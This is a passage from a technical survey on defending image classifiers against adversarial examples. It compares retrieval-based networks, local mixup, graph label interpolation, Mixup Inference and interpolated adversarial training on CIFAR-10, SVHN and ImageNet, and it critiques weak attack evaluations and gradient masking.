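3. Give each neighbour $x_k$ the score $\beta_k=\phi(x_k)^\top U\,\phi(x)$, where $U$ is a matrix learned in training.
4. Turn the scores into weights $\alpha_k$ with the softmax function, so that they are positive and add up to 1.
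5. Average the neighbours' features with these weights and pass the result to a final classifier $g$.

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of attention, a standard way for a network to learn how much weight to give each of several items. The features of $x$ affect only the choice of neighbours and their weights, and are not passed to the final classifier. The web-scale defence is similar but averages the neighbours' predictions instead of their features.

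Suppose that $K=3$ and that the features have two dimensions. The input has the features (1, 0). Two neighbours belong to class A, with features (2, 0) and (1, 0.5), and one belongs to class B, with features (0, 3). If $U$ leaves the features unchanged, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The average is

$$0.665\,(2,0)+0.245\,(1,0.5)+0.090\,(0,3)\approx(1.58,\;0.39).$$

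If $g$ predicts A whenever the first feature is larger than the second, it predicts A here. If an attacker then moves the input's features to (0, 1) without changing the neighbours, the scores become 0, 0.5 and 3. The class-B neighbour gets 88% of the weight, and the average moves to (0.16, 2.69), which $g$ labels B.

If the third neighbour had also belonged to class A, with features such as (3, 1), $g$ would have predicted A whatever the weights were, so the attacker would have had to change which images the search returns.

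### Local mixup

The possible weighted averages of three neighbours form a triangle in feature space, but ordinary training uses only the point given by the attention weights. Local mixup trains $g$ on the rest of the triangle by drawing the weights at random, with every point equally likely, and using them to average both the neighbours' features and their labels. In the example, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the features (1.3, 0.75) and the label "80% A, 20% B".

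Manifold Mixup draws pairs at random, so with ten equally common classes about 90% of pairs come from different classes. An image's nearest neighbours mostly share a class, so averaging their labels usually gives that class. Local mixup therefore mainly trains $g$ to give a constant prediction within a cluster and a gradually changing one where classes meet.

### Does the gain come from retrieval or from mixing?

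Zhao and Cho tested RaCNN with and without local mixup, so the effect of interpolation can be separated from that of nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10, they used a small network with six convolutional layers and searched the dataset's 50,000 training images for neighbours. The attacks in the table target the search features $\phi'$, and the numbers after their names are perturbation sizes.

| CIFAR-10 | No attack | FGSM, 0.0001 | FGSM, 0.0004 | Iterative FGSM, 0.00008 |
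|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 85.15% | 14.05% | 4.22% | 2.59% |
| RaCNN, $K=5$ | 72.57% | 42.97% | 24.55% | 45.46% |
| RaCNN, $K=5$, local mixup | 75.60% | 46.37% | 28.11% | 48.12% |
| RaCNN, $K=10$ | 79.52% | 52.95% | 33.77% | 55.27% |
| RaCNN, $K=10$, local mixup | 80.80% | 53.00% | 33.47% | 54.36% |

Under the smaller FGSM attack, retrieval with five neighbours raised accuracy by 28.9 points, and local mixup added another 3.4. With ten neighbours, retrieval raised accuracy by 38.9 points and local mixup added almost nothing. Even the 3.4-point gain may mostly reflect better classification in general, because local mixup also raised accuracy on unaltered images by 3.0 points.

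On SVHN, where RaCNN searched a separate set of 531,000 images, mixing helped more.

| SVHN | No attack | FGSM, 0.0002 | FGSM, 0.0008 | Iterative FGSM, 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 95.48% | 42.09% | 21.61% | 11.17% |
| RaCNN, $K=5$ | 90.78% | 64.87% | 39.44% | 63.41% |
| RaCNN, $K=5$, local mixup | 91.64% | 68.31% | 43.73% | 65.75% |
| RaCNN, $K=10$ | 92.19% | 64.94% | 37.73% | 62.70% |
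| RaCNN, $K=10$, local mixup | 92.49% | 68.72% | 43.49% | 65.50% |

With ten neighbours, local mixup added 3.8 points under the smaller FGSM attack and 5.8 under the larger one, but only 0.3 on unaltered images. Better general classification can't explain the larger gains under attack, so mixing made the network more resistant to FGSM. Retrieval added much more, 22.9 points under the smaller attack and 16.1 under the larger one.

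Zhao and Cho suggest that local mixup helps less with ten neighbours than with five because it has to cover 45 pairs of images instead of ten. This fits the results on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN, where the gain under FGSM was larger with ten neighbours.

RaCNN lost between 4.4 and 12.6 points of accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and between 3.0 and 4.7 on unaltered SVHN images. The loss was smallest with ten neighbours and local mixup.

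### Two measures of attack size

The sizes in these tables are much smaller than they would be in the usual measures. They are mean squared changes:

$$\frac{\|x-\tilde x\|^2}{n\,(\max-\min)^2},$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered image, $n$ is the number of pixel values, and $\max-\min$ is their range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a size of 0.0001 means a typical change of $\sqrt{0.0001}=0.01$ per pixel value, or about 2.6/255. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.55. The largest FGSM attack on CIFAR-10 in the paper, 0.0004, comes to about 5.1/255, which is still below the usual budget of 8/255.

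For its PGD test on ImageNet, the paper uses the same unsquared relative distance as the web-scale experiments, again with a limit of 0.06. For an image whose pixel values are all 0.5, that limit would be 0.0009 in the first measure. An attack of size 0.06 in relative distance therefore looks 600 times as large as one of size 0.0001 in the first measure, but it changes each pixel of such an image only about three times as much.

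Under this PGD attack, a plain ResNet-18 fell from 69.5% accuracy to 3.1%, and RaCNN fell from 60.2% to 25.9%. A randomised version, which retrieves more than $K$ neighbours and then picks $K$ of them at random, had 28.4% accuracy. Averaging over several crops of the image gave 41.5%.

Zhao and Cho accept that RaCNN does not beat the best defences that transform the input. They describe it as "by far" the best proactive defence, apparently meaning one built into the network. But the only other such defence in their comparison, adversarial logit pairing, kept 24.5%, which RaCNN beat by 1.4 points, or by 3.9 with randomisation.

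### What the attacks left out

Zhao and Cho defined two attack scenarios. In the direct attack, the attacker has access to the whole network but not to the search engine or the stored images. The PGD test is a direct attack.

In the retrieval attack, the attacker has the search features $\phi'$ and a classifier $g'$ trained with them. The attacker creates examples that fool $g'$ and hopes they also disturb the search. RaCNN doesn't use $g'$ to make predictions. For the smaller datasets, the 2018 preprint lists the final layers of $g'$ as used only in this attack.

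The CIFAR-10 and SVHN tables give results for the retrieval attack, the milder of the two on those datasets. Zhao and Cho plot the direct attack's results only as curves, but they report that it did much more damage. Neither attack searches for a perturbation that works against both the neighbour search and the final classifier at once.

The SVHN results suggest that the retrieval attack mostly targeted the wrong network. Its examples were designed to fool the plain network, but RaCNN learned its own features $\phi$ separately. At a perturbation size of 0.0002, moving from one gradient step to many reduced the plain network's accuracy from 42.09% to 11.17%, but reduced the accuracy of RaCNN, with ten neighbours and local mixup, only from 68.72% to 65.50%.

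A plain network trained separately might also resist such attacks to some extent, since attacks can weaken when they transfer, as they did in the tests of Mądry and colleagues. Part of the 38.9 points credited to retrieval on CIFAR-10 may therefore not come from using neighbours. The paper does not test a second plain network on the same altered images, which would have shown how large that part is.

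RaCNN's results against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools its target, have a similar weakness. On CIFAR-10, the version with ten neighbours and local mixup had 73.63% accuracy with a size limit of 0.00001 and 71.26% with a limit eight times larger. DeepFool stops once it has fooled $g'$, so raising the limit barely strengthens it. The Carlini-Wagner attack probably failed against DkNN for a similar reason.

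The direct attack faces a different obstacle because the search has no gradient. The only exact gradient from RaCNN's output back to the input runs through the attention weights. In the three-neighbour example, following this gradient could change the label only while a class-B image was among the neighbours. Zhao and Cho write in a footnote that the non-differentiable search engine "further contributes to the increased robustness", an effect that Athalye and colleagues would call gradient masking.

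An attacker who knows $\phi'$ could get around the missing gradient by matching the image's search features to those of a guide image from another class. If the search then returned only images of that class, the weights would no longer matter. Neither scenario included this attack.

The most complete test was probably the Boundary attack, which uses only a system's final labels and so needs no gradients. RaCNN did well against it, but the paper again reports the results only as curves, and the ImageNet test used just 200 images because the attack is slow.

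### A harder test on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Zhao and Cho used the same fixed ResNet-18 features for the search and for the classifier, so $\phi$ and $\phi'$ were identical. They also started $g$ as a copy of $g'$. Examples that fool $g'$ should therefore transfer better, and RaCNN's advantage under FGSM was indeed much smaller. The table shows top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

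| ImageNet, top-5 | No attack | FGSM, 0.0001 | Iterative, 0.00001 | Iterative, 0.00004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 88.98% | 15.00% | 9.59% | 1.82% |
| RaCNN, $K=10$, local mixup | 77.68% | 20.17% | 77.28% | 17.67% |

Under FGSM, RaCNN gained 5 points over the plain network and gave up 11 on unaltered images. (The paper's text describes this as a fall from 77.68 to 0.20, which mixes a percentage with a proportion.)

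Against the smallest iterative attack, which changes a typical pixel by less than 1/255, RaCNN lost almost no accuracy, while the plain network lost nearly all of it. At four times that size, RaCNN's accuracy was below 18%. The search seems to give real protection against very small changes, but it stops working at sizes well below the usual perturbation budgets.

Randomisation greatly improved robustness to the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but it did not solve the problem. On ImageNet, the randomised version became less robust when Zhao and Cho strengthened the attack, although RaCNN remained more robust than the plain network.

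Zhao and Cho found that most of the images retrieved for an altered photograph still showed a similar subject, and concluded that RaCNN's robustness comes largely from its search. They suggest that searching raw pixels would withstand any attack too small for people to notice, but would reduce accuracy. The reduction could be severe, since kNN on raw pixels classifies even unaltered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images badly.

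### Did RaCNN learn its features?

Verma and colleagues write that Zhao and Cho's RaCNN mixes neighbours in a fixed feature space, whereas Manifold Mixup passes gradients back to the layers before the mixing. This difference would matter, because Manifold Mixup lost most of its gain in ordinary accuracy when they blocked those gradients.

The contrast is only partly right. RaCNN's search features $\phi'$ are fixed on every dataset, and the features it mixes are also fixed on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, however, Zhao and Cho trained $\phi$, which produces the features that local mixup averages, from scratch together with $g$. They describe training everything except the search by backpropagation, and mention no exception for the mixing steps. The earlier layers could therefore adapt to the mixing on these two datasets, much as they do in Manifold Mixup.

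This could have been a useful test of whether such adaptation improves robustness. But the features were fixed for ImageNet, and the paper has no ImageNet version without local mixup, so we can't tell whether mixing helped less there.

### Nearest neighbours on Manifold Mixup features

Another way to combine the two ideas is to train a network with Manifold Mixup and then classify each input by its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. Verma and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18. The last column repeats the errors of the same kind of network classifying with its own output.

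| Training | kNN on features | Network's own output |
|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 6.09% | 4.83% |
| Input mixup | 5.54% | 3.82% |
| Manifold Mixup | 5.16% | 2.95% |

Manifold Mixup gave the best features for kNN, but it lowered the kNN error by only 0.9 points, compared with 1.9 for the network's own error. In every row, kNN was less accurate than the network that supplied its features.

Verma and colleagues ran this test only on unaltered images, to measure the quality of the features. Lower error doesn't imply more robustness, since the most accurate features in Sitawarin and Wagner's MNIST experiments were also the easiest to attack.

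The flatter class representations that Manifold Mixup produces could help a nearest-neighbour classifier if they bring an input closer to stored examples of its own class. But the training does not limit how far a small pixel change can move the features. Running the ASK attack on these three classifiers would test whether mixing makes the neighbour vote harder to change.

### Interpolating labels across a graph

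*Graph Interpolating Activation Improves Both Natural and Robust Accuracies* (Wang and Osher, 2019) interpolates labels, whereas RaCNN interpolates features. It replaces the softmax output of a trained network with a graph of nearest neighbours, through which labels spread from stored examples to new images.

The method takes a batch of new images and a set of labelled ones, called the template, and computes features for all of them. It links each image to its nearest neighbours, with a weight $w(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\sigma^2}$ that shrinks as the distance between their features grows. For each class, it then finds scores $u$ that minimise

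$$\tfrac12\sum_{x,y}w(x,y)\,\big(u(x)-u(y)\big)^2,$$

while the template images keep their known scores of 1 or 0. The sum is small when close neighbours have similar scores. At the minimum, each new image's score is a weighted average of its neighbours' scores, including those of other new images.

Suppose a chain of images runs from a template image of class A, through new images $x_1$ and $x_2$, to a template image of class B, and every link has a weight of 1. The scores for class A must satisfy $u_1=(1+u_2)/2$ and $u_2=u_1/2$, so $u_1=2/3$ and $u_2=1/3$. The scores fall evenly along the chain, from 1 at the class A template to 0 at the class B template.

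Known labels have too little influence when the template is small, so Wang and Osher give labelled images extra weight. In this example, their formula changes the scores to 0.71 and 0.29. The example also shows that a prediction can depend on which other images are in the batch, because $x_1$ has no direct link to class B.

The template must contain every class. If its images are drawn at random and the classes are equally common, covering all $N$ classes takes $N(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N)$ draws on average, which is about 29 for CIFAR-10 and 7,485 for a thousand classes. Picking the images class by class avoids the extra draws. Wang and Osher used a template of 500 images in their attack experiments.

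Work combining interpolation with nearest neighbours reports much higher accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. An earlier paper on the same kind of output layer, *Adversarial Defense via Data Dependent Activation Function and Total Variation Minimization* (2018), reports an improvement of around 23% for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10.

These gains depend on how good the attacker's gradients were. Wang and Osher considered the graph's gradient too hard to compute, both for training and for attacks, so they trained an ordinary linear output layer alongside the graph and used its gradient instead. FGSM and its iterative version therefore used the gradient of a layer that does not make the final prediction.

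A closer approximation is possible because, as long as each image keeps the same neighbours, the scores solve a system of linear equations whose solution an attacker can differentiate with standard methods. The better substitute in the ASK attack lowered DkNN's robust accuracy by 13 to 26 points, so an improvement of around 23% could come largely from a poor substitute. Testing the graph layer with its own gradient would show whether it does.

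Wang and Osher regard Verma and colleagues' Manifold Mixup as a simpler form of their own interpolation, extended to hidden layers. Verma and colleagues stress that Wang and Osher's graph method interpolates only at the output and does not pass gradients through the interpolation. For robustness, the more important difference is that the graph method still uses stored examples when it classifies, while Manifold Mixup uses them only in training.

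### Mixup Inference and its re-test

Mixup Inference also uses stored images when it classifies an input, but it picks them at random instead of searching for the nearest ones. The original experiments averaged the network's predictions for 30 mixtures of the input with stored images. One variant draws images that share the input's predicted label. The other, MI-OL, draws from the other classes and resists a wider range of attacks, but loses some accuracy on unperturbed images.

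The original paper, *Mixup Inference*, mostly tested attacks that ignored the mixing. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with PGD at 8/255. Interpolated adversarial training is adversarial training that also mixes images.

| Training | Method at classification | No attack | 10 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input mixup | None | 93.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Input mixup | Random cropping | 83.3% | 31.2% | 28.3% |
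| Ordinary | MI-OL | 81.6% | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| Input mixup | MI-OL | 83.9% | 26.1% | 18.3% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | None | 89.7% | 46.7% | 42.5% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | MI-OL | 84.2% | 64.5% | 63.3% |

The first row strengthens the suspicion that Kim and colleagues used a weak attack. Their input mixup network kept 51.82% accuracy under 10 attack steps with almost the same nominal budget, while the larger network here kept only 3.6%.

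MI-OL worked much better on a network trained with input mixup than on an ordinary one, so the method uses what the network learned from mixtures. But random cropping helped the mixup network even more and needed no stored images.

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested the strongest version, MI-OL with interpolated adversarial training. Its accuracy was about 63% under attacks that ignored the mixing and about 57% under the original adaptive attack. The small gap made them suspicious, because an attack that takes a defence into account should normally do much better than one that ignores it.

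The source code shows that the adaptive attack was weak because it averaged the perturbations found for separate mixtures, instead of averaging the gradients at each step. Suppose three mixtures have gradients of +10, −1 and −1 for the same pixel. The average gradient is positive, so the attacker should raise the pixel. Three separate attacks would move it by $+\epsilon$, $-\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, for an average of $-\epsilon/3$, which is the wrong direction.

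Tramèr and colleagues followed the gradient through the whole defence, including the mixing step. They used as many mixtures as the defence did and drew new images at every step. With 50 steps of 1/255, accuracy fell to 43.9%, and they expected a longer attack to lower it further.

Without Mixup Inference, the same network kept 42.5% accuracy. The remaining gain of 1.4 points is smaller than the sampling error, which is about 1.6 points for a test on 1,000 images. The defence also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.7% to 84.2%.

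## Does interpolation help when added to adversarial training?

Interpolation makes adversarially trained networks more accurate on unaltered images, but it adds little or no robustness. Mixing hidden representations works about as well as mixing inputs. The largest reported gains in robustness are probably due to testing with weak attacks.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training looks for network weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget:

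$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

No efficient method solves the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so each training step approximates it by running PGD against the current network. With seven PGD steps, an update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2020) builds on a common explanation, that many features help to classify ordinary images but are too weak to survive an attack. Suppose that each of 3,000 features averages 0.02 for class A and −0.02 for class B, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. A classifier that adds them up is right about 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.03 reverses the sign of every average, and accuracy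 falls to about 14%. A robust classifier has to ignore these features, so it loses the information they contain.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of robust models with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. These figures are approximate, because Bunzel had to use a related architecture as the reference for about half the models.

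### How strong is adversarial training now?

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. This very large, adversarially trained network was published in 2024 and also learned from 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same list, and an ordinary network has 0%.

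Bunzel names a different top model, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. That model adds an operation to the first model after training, and an attack adapted to this operation lowered the model's accuracy to 73.10%.

Harder datasets leave more room for improvement. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy at 8/255. For ImageNet, Bunzel reports that 30 robust models average 46.69% robust accuracy at the smaller budget of 4/255 and 73.12% accuracy without an attack.

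### Mixing clean images and adversarial examples separately

Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, tried to reduce the cost in ordinary accuracy. Their method, IAT, dates from 2019 and has four steps:

1. Mix pairs of unaltered images and their labels, and compute the loss $L_c$.
2. Attack the unmixed images with PGD.
3. Mix pairs of the resulting adversarial examples, average their original labels in the same way, and compute the loss $L_a$.
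4. Update the weights to reduce $(L_c+L_a)/2$.

The mixing can be input mixup or Manifold Mixup. Lamb and colleagues compared their method with adversarial training that also used both unaltered and adversarial images, so the mixing is the main difference.

Mixing images after the attack could weaken training. Suppose PGD raises a pixel by 8/255 in one image and lowers the same pixel by 8/255 in the other. With $\lambda=0.7$, the pixel changes by only $(0.7\times8-0.3\times8)/255=3.2/255$ in the mixed image. The combined perturbation is also unlikely to be the worst one for the mixed image, since PGD never attacked that image.

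### Is the gain in ordinary accuracy or in robustness?

Lamb and colleagues trained wide residual networks (WRN) and PreActResNet18 with seven PGD steps at 8/255. The table gives accuracies at an attack budget of 8/255, calculated from their error rates.

| Dataset and network | Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN | Adversarial | 87.68% | 58.13% | 45.13% |
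| | IAT, inputs | 93.55% | 66.17% | 45.11% |
| | IAT, hidden layers | 93.52% | 64.82% | 44.82% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | Adversarial | 85.88% | 51.44% | 39.00% |
| | IAT, inputs | 89.88% | 59.29% | 38.38% |
| | IAT, hidden layers | 89.70% | 57.52% | 38.20% |
| SVHN, WRN | Adversarial | 93.86% | 70.90% | 46.53% |
| | IAT, inputs | 96.53% | 77.92% | 41.60% |
| | IAT, hidden layers | 96.62% | 77.70% | 47.21% |
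| SVHN, PreActResNet18 | Adversarial | 94.73% | 73.22% | 45.60% |
| | IAT, inputs | 96.37% | 76.43% | 45.38% |
| | IAT, hidden layers | 96.39% | 75.05% | 45.87% |

IAT improved accuracy on unaltered images by 1.6 to 5.9 points. On CIFAR-10 with the wide network, it recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Mixup's usual benefit can't explain all of this gain, because input mixup lowered the ordinary network's error by only 1.2 points.

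Accuracy under FGSM also rose in every case, but accuracy under 20 steps of PGD changed by less than one point in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was mixing inputs on SVHN, which lowered it by 4.9 points. Even with adversarial training, mixing helps much more against a one-step attack than against a longer one.

The same experiments provide the missing PGD results for Manifold Mixup without adversarial training. Under 20-step PGD, its accuracy was about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 5% to 6% on SVHN. With PreActResNet18 on SVHN, its accuracy was 27.5% under seven-step PGD, which fits the idea that mixing increases the number of steps an attack needs but does not stop it.

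Lamb and colleagues also varied the attack budget for PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10. All the attacks below took 20 steps.

| Budget | Adversarial training | IAT, inputs | IAT, hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.88% | 89.88% | 89.70% |
| 1/255 | 78.56% | 82.10% | 81.76% |
| 2/255 | 71.46% | 74.43% | 74.29% |
| 5/255 | 56.32% | 54.97% | 56.77% |
| 8/255 | 39.00% | 38.38% | 38.20% |
| 10/255 | 25.34% | 21.51% | 22.95% |

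IAT's advantage is largest with no attack, shrinks as the attack budget grows, and then reverses. Its better accuracy under small attacks therefore probably comes from its better ordinary accuracy.

Giving unaltered images more weight in the training loss is a simpler way to improve ordinary accuracy, but it was less effective than IAT. With 80% of the weight on unaltered images, plain adversarial training reached 87.80% without an attack and 41.44% under seven PGD steps. IAT with 60% of the weight on them did better on both, at 90.11% and 43.52%. Raising that weight to 80% lowered IAT's accuracy under PGD to 35.58% and didn't improve its ordinary accuracy.

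### Does mixing hidden layers beat mixing inputs?

The two versions of IAT, input mixing and hidden-layer mixing, were within 0.2 points of each other on unaltered images. Under 20 steps of PGD, they were within half a point in three of the four settings. In the fourth, SVHN with the wide network, hidden-layer mixing did 5.6 points better, mainly because input mixing did badly there. Input mixing was slightly better under FGSM in all four settings.

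The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layer, because Lamb and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ for inputs and $\alpha=2$ for hidden layers. Still, hidden-layer mixing has no consistent advantage here, though it clearly improved accuracy in ordinary training. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison under stronger attacks.

Adversarial training may also work against the flattening that Manifold Mixup produces. For each MNIST class, Lamb and colleagues divided the sum of the features' singular values by the largest one. A lower ratio means flatter features. The ratio averaged 3.3 across the ten digits for ordinary training, 2.4 for Manifold Mixup and 5.4 for adversarial training with PGD. The most robust training method produced the least flat features, so flatness is a poor sign of robustness.

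Lamb and colleagues connect this to the drop in ordinary accuracy. They argue that adversarially trained networks compress information less and therefore generalise worse. As further evidence, they trained a small network to fit 10,000 random labels from fixed features. It fitted 97.00% of them from adversarially trained features and 92.08% from ordinary ones, so the adversarially trained features kept more detail about individual images.

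### Longer and transferred attacks on IAT

At a budget of 5/255, increasing PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point or less. Accuracy at 1,000 steps was 56.17% for adversarial training, 54.44% for IAT with inputs and 56.40% for IAT with hidden layers. Attacks transferred between these networks were much weaker than white-box attacks, leaving 71% to 75% accuracy instead of 55% to 57%. Neither test shows signs of gradient masking.

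Outside evidence points the same way. In the Mixup Inference experiments, a network trained with IAT lost only about four points of accuracy when PGD went from 10 steps to 200. Extra steps of the same attack can't reveal every weakness, though, and RobustBench does not list IAT. (It does list a different method with a similar name, Adversarial Interpolation Training, at 36.45%.)

Lamb and colleagues also extended the slope-penalty theory of mixup to IAT. They prove that the mixed adversarial loss is approximately an upper bound on the loss when a small extra perturbation is added to the PGD perturbation. This suggests that mixing should preserve or improve robustness. But the proof again assumes two classes and a constant slope around each attacked image, and it doesn't predict the drop on SVHN or the weaker results at 10/255.

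### Mixing towards the adversarial example

Mixtures of ordinary images leave many directions untested, including some that an attacker can use. Adversarial Vertex Mixup (AVmixup) instead mixes each image with a point in the direction of its own adversarial perturbation. If PGD finds the perturbation $\delta$ for an image $x$, the method draws a random point between $x$ and the adversarial vertex $x+\gamma\delta$, then trains on that point with a mixed label.

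Lee and colleagues used $\gamma=2$ for most of their tests, which places the adversarial example halfway between the original image and the vertex. On CIFAR-10, the label is 100% the correct class at the original image and 10% each of the ten classes at the vertex. The label at the adversarial example is therefore 55% the correct class and 5% each of the others. Training on these labels teaches the network to lose confidence gradually as an attack grows.

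The tests used a wide residual network and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column gives results for a version of PGD that uses the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares the class scores directly.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner loss, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.88% | 47.69% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| Adversarial, softened labels | 87.28% | 53.49% | 50.87% | 50.60% |
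| AVmixup | 93.24% | 62.67% | 58.23% | 53.63% |

AVmixup beat adversarial training by 15.0 points under 10 PGD steps, 11.9 under 20 steps and 6.3 with the other loss. Softened labels alone, which assign 80% to the correct class everywhere, accounted for about half of the 6.3-point gain. Since the gain shrank with each change of attack, a stronger attack might remove more of it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that AVmixup "may not be able to withstand other types of attacks".

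The improvement in accuracy on unperturbed images is more certain because it doesn't depend on the choice of attack. It was 6.4 points on CIFAR-10, 13.5 on CIFAR-100, 3.2 on SVHN and 12.6 on TinyImageNet. Under a 20-step PGD attack, accuracy improved by 13.3 points on CIFAR-100, 3.7 on SVHN and 7.2 on TinyImageNet.

### An implausibly high score

Lee and colleagues also combined AVmixup with Feature Scatter, a form of adversarial training that uses the relationships between training images to create adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the combination had 81.88% accuracy under 100 PGD steps and 69.50% under 100 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss. The 81.88% is eight percentage points above the best robust accuracy on RobustBench in 2026.

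The result is very unlikely to reflect real robustness. Lee and colleagues measured 67.35% accuracy for Feature Scatter alone under 100 PGD steps, but RobustBench lists it at 36.64% under AutoAttack. RobustBench does not list the combination.

With $\gamma=1$, the vertex is the adversarial example itself. The table shows how accuracy depended on the share of the label given to the correct class at each end, and these results suggest what went wrong.

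| Correct-class share, original image | Correct-class share, adversarial example | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner loss, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 53.42% | 56.72% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 57.67% | 55.18% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 71.55% | 63.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 74.43% | 62.87% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 78.70% | 62.96% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 82.31% | 71.88% |

Accuracy under PGD was highest when the network was trained to be more confident about the adversarial example than about the original image. This training makes the loss fall in the direction the attack took. An attacker who follows the gradient to increase the loss may then move away from harmful perturbations, which would be gradient masking.

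On CIFAR-100, the combination was slightly more accurate under FGSM (78.92%) than without an attack (78.62%), so the attack was evidently following a poor gradient. Lee and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to a property of AVmixup.

### Mixing in a latent space

*Boost Off/On-Manifold Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning with Latent Representation Mixup* (2023) addresses a different weakness of adversarial training, which is that robustness to one attack often doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. Its method, LarepMixup, mixes compact representations of two images and creates new training images from the result. The aim is to resist attacks both on and off the data manifold.

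The method mixes representations in two ways. Suppose two images have the representations (2, 0, 4) and (0, 6, 2). Convex mixing with equal weights gives their average, (1, 3, 3). Binary mask mixing takes each number from one image or the other, for example (2, 6, 4), so it can combine whole attributes of the two images without averaging them.

The paper reports robustness "competitive" with leading mixup methods on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a ten-class version of ImageNet. That is a low standard, because networks trained with mixup alone lose nearly all their accuracy under PGD at 8/255. This result doesn't show that the method would outperform adversarial training or make it more effective when the two are combined.

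### Blending images or pasting patches?

The best evidence on mixing under strong attacks comes from *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021). They added input mixup and other image alterations to TRADES adversarial training, then attacked the networks at 8/255 with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD and MultiTargeted, another gradient attack.

Earlier researchers had found that altering training images with methods such as input mixup didn't help adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues traced the problem to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack starts to fall on test images while it still rises on training images. Input mixup prevented this fall, but the network's best accuracy under attack was lower with mixup than with random cropping.

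Mixup became useful when they averaged the network's weights over the course of training:

$$\theta'\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta'+0.001\,\theta .$$

Here $\theta$ holds the current weights and $\theta'$ the running average, which the final classifier uses. Averaging works best when the networks it combines are equally good but make different mistakes. If robust accuracy is falling, the average includes worse and worse networks. Mixing keeps robust accuracy steady, so the average can benefit from the differences between networks.

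With weight averaging, a wide residual network trained with random cropping had 54.44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Input mixup added 0.91 points, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, added 3.06 points. Random cropping also had a larger effect than mixup, since the same network trained on unaltered images had 49.74% robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose and images were blended more strongly. The best setting was $\alpha=0.2$, which leaves most images nearly unmixed. CutMix and similar methods worked best with large patches that changed much of the image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine detail that a robust network needs, while a pasted patch keeps the detail within each region. They did not test mixing at hidden layers. Such mixing leaves the pixels intact but may blur the same details after the first few layers.

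The 0.91-point gain is small but more credible than AVmixup's much larger one, because it was measured against a stronger attack. CutMix's gain also held for every architecture tested, at 1.8 to 3.6 points on CIFAR-10. On SVHN it was only 0.5 points, probably because a pasted patch can cover the digit that determines the label.

Adding training images has since helped much more than mixing. The largest network in the CutMix experiments had 60.07% robust accuracy. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), the same architecture reached 64.20% with a million generated images. RobustBench lists a 2023 version, trained with 50 million images from a better generator, at 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% accuracy on unaltered images. IAT's wide network had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, but only about 45% under the weaker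 PGD attack. IAT still has the advantage of needing no generated images and almost no extra computation.
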